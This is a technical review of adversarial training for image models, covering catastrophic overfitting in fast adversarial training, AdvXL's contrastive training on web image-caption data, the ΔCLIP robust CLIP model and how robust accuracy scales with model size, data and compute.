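Research from 2025 and 2026 gives better ways to detect a collapse, though most of the experiments use a ResNet-18 on small images at 8/255, twice AdvXL's radius. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 methods for fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel images in 200 classes. All networks trained for 100 epochs with the same settings and no additional data. The best single-step method on Tiny-ImageNet reached 19.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.8%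 for multi-step PGD with averaged weights, and took 40% as long.

Many of the other methods were unstable. Wong and colleagues' random start averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, and a more recent method averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao conclude that stability tends to get worse as the dataset gets harder. ImageNet and web images are harder still, so the smaller radius may be a large part of why AdvXL's training is stable.

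A collapse in robustness is hard to notice during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 25 batches and found that the main drop in robustness took 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the training loss hardly changed. Testing with a weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse, since accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the model lost its robustness to PGD-10. At AdvXL's scale, testing only once per pass through the data would be far too late, because one pass through DataComp-1B is 1.3 billion images.

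A change in the attack's direction was an earlier warning sign. Pan found that the cosine between the single-step perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes a sign that takes less compute to check. Shortly before a collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it. The thesis proposes a penalty to prevent this.

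Two papers from 2026 examine what the network learns during catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker adds to training images so that the network associates it with a certain class. Because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, the perturbation contains information about that label, and the network can learn to classify from the perturbation instead of the image. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises so much.

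Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a network is prone to collapse when the radius is raised for images it classifies with low confidence, but not for those it classifies with high confidence. They divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by confidence and raised the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time, leaving the others at 8/255. To prevent collapse, they give each image its own radius between 4/255 and 12/255, with smaller radii for less confident predictions. Web images with inaccurate captions probably include many low-confidence cases, which is a reason to be cautious about raising the radius in AdvXL's first stage above 4/255, the lower end of that range.

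*SORA* (2026) groups most other remedies by whether they add randomness to the attack, add a penalty to the loss or adapt the step size. Pan instead resets the weights when robust accuracy drops. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's experiments this average kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. His method tests the model with PGD-10 after every epoch and resets the weights to the average if robust accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step PGD with averaged weights.

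The timing of the reset is critical. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and ended at 7.9%. The reset also failed with plain FGSM, because the average drifted along with the weights. In AdvXL, a check every few hundred batches would need only a small set of images and a PGD-10 attack at 84 pixels, which would take negligible compute compared with training on 5.12 billion samples.

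## Using captions instead of class labels

The web images in LAION-400M and DataComp-1B have captions but no ImageNet classes, so they lack the label $y$ that the usual min-max objective needs. AdvXL uses the captions instead. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image encoder learns to produce a matching vector while the attack pushes the two apart. Wang and colleagues take the text encoder from CLIPA, a low-compute version of CLIP training, and keep its weights frozen.

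### The contrastive loss under attack

Take a batch of $n$ image-caption pairs. The image encoder $f^I$ turns image $I_i$ into a vector $h^I_i$, and the text encoder $f^T$ turns caption $T_i$ into a vector $h^T_i$. Both vectors have length 1, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{\exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau)}\right]$$

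The first fraction is the probability of matching caption $i$ with its own image out of the $n$ images in the batch. The second is the probability of matching image $i$ with its own caption. The temperature $\tau$ works as in TeCoA, but here the model learns its value.

The adversarial version is

$$\min_{\theta_I}\ \sum_{(I_i,T_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f^I,\,f^T,\,I_i+\delta,\,T_i\big)$$

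where $\theta_I$ contains only the weights of the image encoder. The attack changes pixels and never captions, so the text vectors stay the same through every attack step. The text encoder therefore needs one forward pass per caption and no backward pass.

### A batch of three pairs

Suppose a batch contains photographs of a dog, a fox and a car, and the encoders give these cosines:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a fox on a rock" | "a red car" |
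|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fox photograph | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Car photograph | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With $\tau=0.1$, the exponentials in the dog's row are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, so the probability of matching the dog photograph with its own caption is 20.1/29.1, or 69%. The probability is the same for the fox and 86% for the car. The loss for the whole batch is 0.30.

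The attack on the dog photograph follows the gradient of the loss. For the second fraction, the gradient with respect to the image's vector is proportional to

$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,h^T_j-h^T_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of matching image $i$ with caption $j$. For the dog, this is −0.31 times the dog caption's vector, plus 0.25 times the fox caption's and 0.06 times the car caption's. The attack thus pushes the image away from its own caption and mostly toward the most similar wrong one.

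If the attack swaps the dog photograph's first two cosines, to 0.20 and 0.30, the probability of the correct caption falls from 69% to 25%. The fox photograph is unchanged, but the dog photograph now matches the fox caption equally well, so the probability of matching that caption with the right image falls from 69% to 48%. The loss for the batch doubles to 0.60. The weight update then changes the image encoder to move the perturbed dog photograph back toward "a dog on a beach". In a real run, the attack perturbs all the images in the batch at once.

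With the contrastive loss, unlike in ordinary classification, the best perturbation for an image depends on the rest of the batch, because the other captions are the only wrong answers available. A batch of three pairs would make the task far too easy. For CLIPA, Li and colleagues use batches of about 32,000 pairs, and AdvXL's recipe for web data follows theirs. A batch of that size will often contain two photographs of a dog on a beach. The loss treats each one's caption as wrong for the other, so part of the attack goes toward matching an image to a caption that already fits it, which makes no real difference.

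### From captions to ImageNet classes

The same text encoder can turn the model into an ImageNet classifier, as in TeCoA. Cross-entropy replaces the contrastive loss, and the text vectors of the 1,000 class names become the final layer. The example code for *delta_clip_h14_336*, a later robust CLIP model, builds a classifier this way from the phrases "a diagram", "a dog", "a cat" and "a beignet". It multiplies each cosine by 100, which is the same as dividing by a temperature of 0.01. If the cosine is 0.30 for the right phrase and 0.20 for the other three, the right phrase gets a probability of 99.99%.

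Fine-tuning on ImageNet can therefore start with a meaningful final layer instead of the randomly initialized one that may have contributed to the failure of Liu and colleagues' CLIP run. Wang and colleagues say they extract classifier weights with the text encoder, but they don't describe the final layer of the ImageNet stages in detail, so it is unclear whether the class vectors stay fixed during those stages.

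The image encoder appears to start from random weights in the web-scale runs, though the AdvXL paper never states this outright. In the paper's final comparison, both AdvXL entries are blank in the column that marks models with pretrained weights. The paper mentions CLIPA weights only for the text encoder, and the code repository gives no CLIP starting weights for the image encoder.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the finished models keep much of what they learned from the captions. It takes robust encoders, including AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g, and trains a single linear layer to map their vectors into CLIP's space. It then tests them on other datasets by comparing image and text vectors under PGD-10 at 1/255. Both AdvXL encoders were consistently more robust than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. They are also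 much larger, so the test can't show how much of the lead came from the web data.

### What the frozen text encoder contributes

The text encoder has already learned from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs. CLIPA training adjusted its vectors to fit those of an ordinary image encoder, so captions of similar-looking things tend to have nearby vectors. AdvXL trains a new image encoder to match these vectors, which passes on part of the text encoder's knowledge. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

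A class label treats every wrong answer alike, while text vectors place a fox closer to a wolf than to a car. Text vectors can't supply robustness, however, because the text encoder never processes images and was trained without attacks. The image encoder has to learn from adversarial examples which visual features survive a perturbation. Distillation could still help it learn the categories faster, which would leave more of the training for robustness.

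No published AdvXL run measures how much the text encoder contributes. One experiment could train the text encoder from random weights alongside the image encoder, on the same adversarial images. Another could keep the labelled images of ImageNet-21k but use the text vectors of their class names as targets. If most of the gain appeared in the second experiment, it would be due to the text encoder rather than the web images.

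The reported compute leaves out both the text encoder's earlier training and its use during the adversarial run. The totals for ViT-L show the second omission. The ImageNet-1k run, which uses labels and no text encoder, takes the equivalent of 282 million forward-backward passes on full-size images, and Wang and colleagues list its compute as 1.7 units. At the same rate, the 1.43 billion such passes in the LAION-400M run would take 8.7 units. The listed total is 8.8, which leaves almost no compute for anything besides the image encoder.

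The omitted compute could be substantial. Li and colleagues' standard schedule is 6.4 epochs of LAION-400M, about 2.56 billion samples, followed by 0.36 epochs at full resolution. AdvXL's ViT-L also processes 2.56 billion web images, but with two passes per image instead of one. If the text encoder came from a CLIPA run with a ViT-L and 112-pixel images, that run would add about 55% to the ViT-L's total. This matters to anyone who has to train the text encoder first. Others can download it for free, and Li and colleagues needed only about three days on eight A100 GPUs to train a complete CLIPA model with a ViT-L.

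Freezing the text encoder also leaves it open to attacks on the text, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues is a weakness of TeCoA and FARE. This is a problem for a search engine that encodes users' queries, but not for an ImageNet classifier, whose developer can compute the class vectors once and store them.

### Noisy captions

A web caption may describe the image accurately, mention only the shop that sells the product, or belong to another image. A wrong caption does extra harm in adversarial training because the attack searches for the perturbation that moves the image furthest from the caption, and the update then pulls the perturbed image toward that caption.

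Li and colleagues shortened LAION-400M captions from 32 tokens to 16 or 8 by keeping nouns first, then adjectives, then other words. This raised the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models with a ViT-B or ViT-L. They suggest that the discarded words may have been noise.

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) adversarially fine-tune an existing CLIP ViT-B/32 on one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses the contrastive loss and a frozen text encoder, as AdvXL does. They argue that attacks on noisy pairs distort the image vectors, so they penalise the distance between an adversarial image's vector and either the clean image's vector or the one the original CLIP produces. This penalty raised average clean accuracy over 14 datasets from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy unchanged at about 35% under AutoAttack at 1/255. A similar penalty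 on the matching probabilities raised robust accuracy to 37.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. AdvXL uses neither penalty and relies on the size of its dataset and a last stage of training with ImageNet's accurate labels.

### How LAION-400M and DataComp-1B were filtered

The other remedy for noise is to remove bad pairs before training. According to Wang and colleagues, the LAION-400M team used CLIP to drop pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, and also removed explicit content.

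Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe a longer process for DataComp-1B:

1. They extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and downloaded about 16.8 billion.
2. They removed unsafe images and text, about 19% of the total, which left 13.6 billion pairs.
3. They removed near-duplicates of the images in their test sets, then drew a random pool of 12.8 billion pairs and blurred the faces.
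4. They kept the pairs that passed two filters. One selects images from clusters near ImageNet-1k's training images, and the other selects the 30% of pairs with the best match between image and caption according to CLIP.

About 1.4 billion pairs passed both filters. Without adversarial training, a CLIP ViT-L/14 that saw 13 billion samples reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when trained on DataComp-1B, compared with 72.8% when trained on LAION-400M for the same number of samples.

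The first filter in the last step favours images that look like ImageNet's, so DataComp-1B is less representative of the web than its size suggests. This probably helps AdvXL more on its main benchmark than it would on medical scans or satellite photographs. The second filter uses another trained model to select data, so AdvXL benefits from earlier web-scale training through its data as well as its text encoder.

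### Overlap with ImageNet's test images

Many ImageNet photographs came from the web, so a web-scale dataset may include images from the validation set, which is used to measure robust accuracy. A model trained on one of these images with a helpful caption could classify it correctly without being robust on new images.

For DataComp-1B, this risk is small. Gadre and colleagues used a copy-detection model to remove near-duplicates of images in 38 test sets, including ImageNet. The model flagged about 3% of the 16.8 billion downloaded images, or roughly 500 million. That is far more than the test sets contain in total, so the model probably also flagged many repeated copies and images that were merely similar. It may still have missed some heavily edited copies.

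LAION-400M is less certain to exclude test images. Wang and colleagues mention only the filters for matching and explicit content and report no overlap check of their own. The ViT-L trained on LAION-400M may therefore have been tested on some of its training images. Any such overlap doesn't affect their record results, which come from DataComp-1B. The frozen text encoder is an unlikely source of leakage even if CLIPA's training data included test images, since it stores nothing about their pixels.

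### Double Visual Defense

AdvXL's final models are ImageNet classifiers, but the same loss can produce a robust CLIP model that works on any set of classes. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, ΔCLIP, with a ViT-H/14 image encoder. The objective is the min-max problem above, and again only the image encoder learns from the attacks. The other half of the paper builds on ΔCLIP to adversarially train a chatbot that accepts images.

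They changed the text side in three ways. First, they trained their own text encoder on clean data, on the same schedule as the adversarial run, and then froze it. Second, they mixed the original captions in equal proportion with synthetic ones, which a language model with image input had written for DataComp-1B. A synthetic caption should describe what is visible, while a web caption may contain a name or a car model that the captioning model can't identify. Third, they added a captioning loss, which trains the model to predict each caption word by word from the image. They say that this loss improved clean and robust accuracy in early experiments but give no figures.

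Training had three stages, all on DataComp-1B:

| Stage | Samples | Image size | Attack | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 pixels | PGD-2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 pixels | PGD-3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 pixels | PGD-4 | 8/255 |

By the same count as for AdvXL, this takes about 7.3 billion full-size passes through the image encoder, three times as many as AdvXL's largest runs. The later stages account for nearly half of these. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The clean run for the text encoder was additional.

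Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE models, which are versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 given a short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255. They measured robust accuracy at 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset, using AutoAttack's two PGD attacks with 100 steps each. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The last row is calculated from their figures for all 15 datasets.

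| Test set | OpenAI CLIP, clean only | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 70.8% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | 68.9% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
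| Aircraft | 31.6% | 11.8% / 2.0% | 22.0% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |
| Average of 15 | 72.5% | 50.5% / 25.0% | 56.4% / 23.8% | 71.2% / 54.6% |

ΔCLIP is more than twice as robust as either rival on average, and its clean accuracy nearly matches that of OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet, it beats TeCoA by 17.5 points under attack, even though TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels. The widest gap is on Stanford Cars, where the attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by less than four points. EuroSAT is the exception, with only 5.0% robust accuracy. Satellite images are probably rare among web photographs that resemble ImageNet's, so ΔCLIP may have trained on few adversarial examples of them.

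Wang, Xie and colleagues say ΔCLIP loses little to no clean accuracy, but OpenAI's CLIP is a lenient baseline because it has a smaller image encoder and was trained on different data. An ordinary CLIP trained on DataComp-1B is closer to a ΔCLIP trained without attacks. As noted above, a ViT-L/14 trained this way reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 4.4 points more than ΔCLIP, with an encoder about half the size. It also processed more than twice as many samples during training, which could account for some of the difference.

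### Training from the start or repairing later

Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness of TeCoA and FARE to overfitting on ImageNet, and the clean scores support this. TeCoA lost less than a point on ImageNet but 51 points on ImageNet-A and 40 on cars. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests of natural variation, which covered classification, segmentation and questions about images.

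ΔCLIP's lead does not prove that adversarial training has to begin from random weights, because ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder, larger images, a larger final radius and thousands of times more adversarial samples than a two-epoch FARE run. Its training data helps even without adversarial training. An ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on cars, while OpenAI's scores 77.9%, so some of ΔCLIP's lead on that dataset comes from better data.

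Xing and colleagues compare the data and the loss in a more controlled way. All their models start from the same CLIP ViT-B/32 and train with two attack steps at 1/255, either on ImageNet or on the million web pairs. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty that keeps the model close to the original CLIP.

| Method | Training data | Clean, 14 datasets | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 62.0% | 0.1% |
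| FARE | ImageNet | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | web pairs | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | web pairs | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Web captions improved on TeCoA by about three points in both columns, with slightly fewer images. Xing and colleagues also had a model write captions for ImageNet's photographs and trained on those with the contrastive loss. This beat the class-label methods, but by less than AdvFLYP did, so both the richer text and the more varied images seem to help. Under PGD-10 on ImageNet itself, PMG-AFT was 8 points more robust than AdvFLYP with both penalties. This advantage from training on ImageNet did not carry over to four other versions of the dataset, with drawings or unusual photographs, where AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

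The baselines may be somewhat weak. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that TeCoA does better with ten attack steps, two epochs and a different optimiser. The results also depend on the test attack. TGA-ZSR, another method in the comparison, had the second-highest robust accuracy under PGD-10 (37.9%), behind AdvFLYP with both penalties, but had 0.07% under AutoAttack.

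Switching from ImageNet labels to web captions in short adversarial fine-tuning gained a few points, whereas ΔCLIP leads TeCoA and FARE by about 30. The model sizes and perturbation radii differ too much to subtract one gain from the other, but the amount of adversarial training and the size of the encoder probably explain more of ΔCLIP's lead than the captions do. Xing and colleagues report that AdvFLYP improves steadily with more web pairs, which fits this explanation.

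Adversarially training ordinary CLIP weights on the same 5.76 billion samples as ΔCLIP would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of training length. If the resulting model matched ΔCLIP, the clean CLIP weights would be useful after all, and a shorter run might be enough. Part of the size difference is easier to remove, because *delta_clip_l14_224*, a released ViT-L/14 version of ΔCLIP, has the same encoder size as the TeCoA and FARE models. However, its model card gives no accuracy figures.

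## How robust accuracy changes with model size, data and compute

AdvXL's largest models differ from earlier robust models in size, training data and training length. To see what each contributes, Wang and colleagues trained eight models, from a ViT-B on ImageNet-1k to a ViT-H on DataComp-1B. All eight had the same second training stage, 38.4 million full-size samples with three attack steps, so they differ only in the network and the first stage.

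| Model | First-stage data | Samples | Image size | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 | 0.5 | 73.4% (73.0%) | 53.0% (52.5%) |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 75.0% (74.8%) | 55.0% (54.7%) |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 | 5.7 | 76.7% (76.5%) | 54.8% (54.9%) |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
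| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 112 | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 84 | 6.3 (8.1) | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 26.6 (38.6) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Compute is in units of 10 billion GFLOPS. The figures in brackets come from a later revision of the paper, and the text below uses the original figures unless it says otherwise. The revision also changes the number of first-stage attack steps for the last two ViT-H runs from one to two, which raises their compute. All the ViT-H runs therefore used two steps, and all the smaller models used one.

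The revised total of 38.6 units also resolves a discrepancy with the 39.6 units that Wang and colleagues list for the final ViT-H. The extra stage at 336 pixels takes about one unit, so the two entries probably describe the same run before and after that stage.

### What changes between the runs

Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1k, with nothing else changed, raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points and took 3.4 times the compute. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H again took more than three times the compute, but robust accuracy changed by −0.2 points, or +0.2 in the revised figures. The ViT-H also used two attack steps and smaller patches, neither of which is likely to have lowered its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unmodified images, still rose by 1.7 points.

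Replacing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k in the first stage, with the same ViT-L and the same number of samples, added 1.1 points (1.4 in the revised figures). This is the only comparison that isolates the effect of the dataset. Training on 256 million samples takes the model through ImageNet-1k 200 times but through ImageNet-21k only about 20 times, so with ImageNet-21k it sees ten times as many different images for the same compute.

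Extending that run from 256 to 789 million samples, or about 60 passes through ImageNet-21k, added another 2.2 points with twice the compute. The longer schedule added more than the new data did. Wang and colleagues still consider the richness and diversity of the data more important, because they had also tried longer schedules for ViT-L on ImageNet-1k and found diminishing returns, though they give no figures for those runs. Training a ViT-L on ImageNet-1k for 789 million samples, which is over 600 epochs, would show how much of the 2.2 points depends on the larger dataset.

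On ImageNet-21k with the long schedule, ViT-H's robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher than ViT-L's. ViT-H used images 84 pixels wide instead of 112, which probably lowered its accuracy somewhat, so the benefit of its size may be larger than 2.2 points. Moving to this data and schedule raised ViT-L by 3.3 points and ViT-H by 5.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need a larger training set to reach their potential, and compare this with language models, where earlier work recommends increasing model size and training data together.

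Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to say how small a difference is meaningful. Three further runs of ViT-L on LAION-400M, with frozen text encoders of different sizes, reached robust accuracies of 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%, so the size of the text encoder hardly matters and chance differences between runs may be small. However, the ViT-B's result fell by half a point between the two versions of the paper. Differences of two points are probably real, but the 0.2-point difference between ViT-L and ViT-H on ImageNet-1k is too small to show which is better.

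### The runs on web images

The runs on web images are harder to interpret. Switching from ImageNet-21k to LAION-400M raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 3.9 points, to 62.2%, but the LAION-400M run also used about 3.2 times as many samples and learned from captions instead of class labels. On ImageNet-21k, a similar increase in samples alone had added 2.2 points. If it added the same here, the web images and captions together would account for the other 1.7 points, but the gain from longer training could easily be smaller or larger at this scale.

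The largest gain between neighbouring rows of the table is 6.0 points, from the ViT-L trained on LAION-400M to the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B, but the network, dataset, schedule, image size and number of attack steps all changed. The ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21k is a better comparison for the DataComp-1B model because it has the same architecture, image size and, according to the revision, number of attack steps. Robust accuracy was 7.7 points higher with DataComp-1B than with ImageNet-21k (68.2% against 60.5%), and the DataComp-1B run used 6.5 times as many samples.

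That gain combines at least four changes: more samples, more distinct images, captions instead of labels, and DataComp-1B's filter for images that resemble ImageNet's. No run trains on web images for the same number of samples as an ImageNet-21k run, so the results don't separate the effect of the data from that of the schedule. Training a ViT-L on 789 million samples from DataComp-1B would largely separate them, and would take only about 3.4 units of compute, less than a tenth of the ViT-H run. The benefit of better filtering is also unknown, because no run compares LAION-400M with DataComp-1B for the same network and schedule.

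### The record under AutoAttack

For the final comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the ViT-H its extra training stage at 336 pixels, trained a ViT-g the same way, and tested both with AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy and the ViT-g 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. Both new models classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.9% for the Swin-L.

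Some of the 11.4-point lead probably comes from larger test images. The AdvXL models were presumably tested at 336 pixels, the size used in their last training stage, while the Swin-L's 59.6% was measured at 224. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-L at 224 pixels, and its robust accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when they tested it on larger images without further training. The ViT-H's results also suggest that image size helps. Its robust accuracy was 68.2% under PGD-20 before the last training stage and 69.8% under the harder AutoAttack after it. Even if the larger images account for two or three points, most of the lead remains.

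Wang and colleagues list 304 million parameters for the ViT-H, a figure that needs correcting before anyone uses it to judge the effect of size. Most of a vision transformer's parameters are in its layers, which together hold about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the vector width. This gives 302 million for a standard ViT-L (24 layers, width 1,024) and 629 million for a standard ViT-H (32 layers, width 1,280).

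The compute totals show that the ViT-H has about 630 million parameters, not the printed 304 million. Its final version took 39.6 units of compute for the equivalent of 2.37 billion full-size passes, or about 167 billion operations per pass, while a ViT-L with the same patch size would need about 80 billion. The ViT-g, at 1,013 million parameters, is 1.6 times as large as the ViT-H and took 1.6 times as much compute on the same schedule. The printed figure would wrongly imply that the ViT-g needed more than three times as many parameters to gain its extra 1.2 points.

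### A rough slope

A simple way to summarise the eight runs is to divide the total gain in robust accuracy by the number of tenfold increases in compute. From the first model in the table to the last, this gives

$$\frac{68.2-53.0}{\log_{10}(26.6/0.5)}=\frac{15.2}{1.73}\approx 8.8$$

or about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute. With the revised figures, the gain is 15.7 points over a 77-fold increase, or 8.3 points per tenfold.

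This gain comes from enlarging the model, data and schedule together, and is weak evidence of what enlarging only one of them would achieve. On ImageNet-1k, going from ViT-B to ViT-L gained only 3.8 points of robust accuracy per tenfold increase in compute, and going from ViT-L to ViT-H gained nothing. Using ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k took no extra compute, not counting the work of collecting and labelling the images.

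Going from ViT-H to ViT-g raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points for 1.6 times the compute, or about 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Only the network changed between these two runs, and most other changes in network size had a lower slope, so this result isn't evidence that returns are falling. If the two models' results differ on one image in ten, the standard error of the 1.2-point difference is about 0.45 points, so the true slope is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points per tenfold.

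Wang and colleagues report no saturation point, and the table supports that for the range they tested. But robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with 30 times the ViT-g's compute would reach 84% robust accuracy, which is the ViT-g's clean accuracy, so the slope must flatten before then unless clean accuracy also keeps rising. So far the gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed from 20 points for the first model in the table to 15 for the last.

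### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

The best architecture also changed with scale. Wang and colleagues trained ConvNeXt models with the same two-stage recipe and compared them with ViTs.

| First-stage data | Model | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

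ConvNeXt was 1.2 points ahead of ViT on ImageNet-1k and 3.7 points behind it on LAION-400M. The first result agrees with Singh and colleagues, who trained only on ImageNet-1k and found that ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem gave the most robust models at every size they tested. With hundreds of millions of images, a ViT can learn the image structure that is built into a ConvNeXt, and perhaps also patterns that ConvNeXt's design makes harder to represent.

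However, ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L are less evenly matched than ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which have nearly the same number of parameters and need similar compute per image. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million. The compute totals imply that ViT-L needs about 60 billion operations per pass and ConvNeXt-L about 35 billion. If robust accuracy rises 9 points with each tenfold increase in compute, using 1.7 times as much compute would account for about two points, more than half of ViT-L's lead.

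AdvXL's small images may also put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. Like Swin, ConvNeXt ends with a 3 by 3 grid when the image is 112 pixels wide. Its filters cover 7 by 7 positions, so at that stage at least 40 of the 49 lie outside the image. Some evidence suggests that this matters. AdvXL's ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% under PGD-20, while Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained on full-size images throughout, reached 55.8% under the harder AutoAttack. The equivalent figures for ViT-B are closer, at 53.0% for AdvXL and 53.5% for Rebuffi and colleagues' full-size run.

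ViT is therefore the better choice for AdvXL's recipe on web data. It is unclear whether ViT would also be better with full-size images and equal compute, since nobody has trained a ConvNeXt on hundreds of millions of images under those conditions.

### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

To predict how a new combination of model and dataset would perform, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that gives the expected loss for any model size and amount of data. A slope through eight mixed runs can't make that prediction. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fits several scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

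The researchers trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training images came from generative models, which let them produce up to 100 million different images per dataset and use each one only once. They made seven kinds of dataset and measured the quality of each with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. A perfect generator would score zero. They trained all the models with TRADES, using ten attack steps.

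One of their formulas for the loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the part of the loss due to the model being too small, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second does the same for the data. The last term, $E'$, is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data from the same generator. Image quality affects two of the constants:

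$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\xi}$$

With perfect images, both brackets equal 1. With worse images, the model needs more data to reach the same loss, and its minimum loss is higher. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best dataset and the two quality exponents to runs on three other datasets. The formula then predicted the losses on two datasets left out of the fit.

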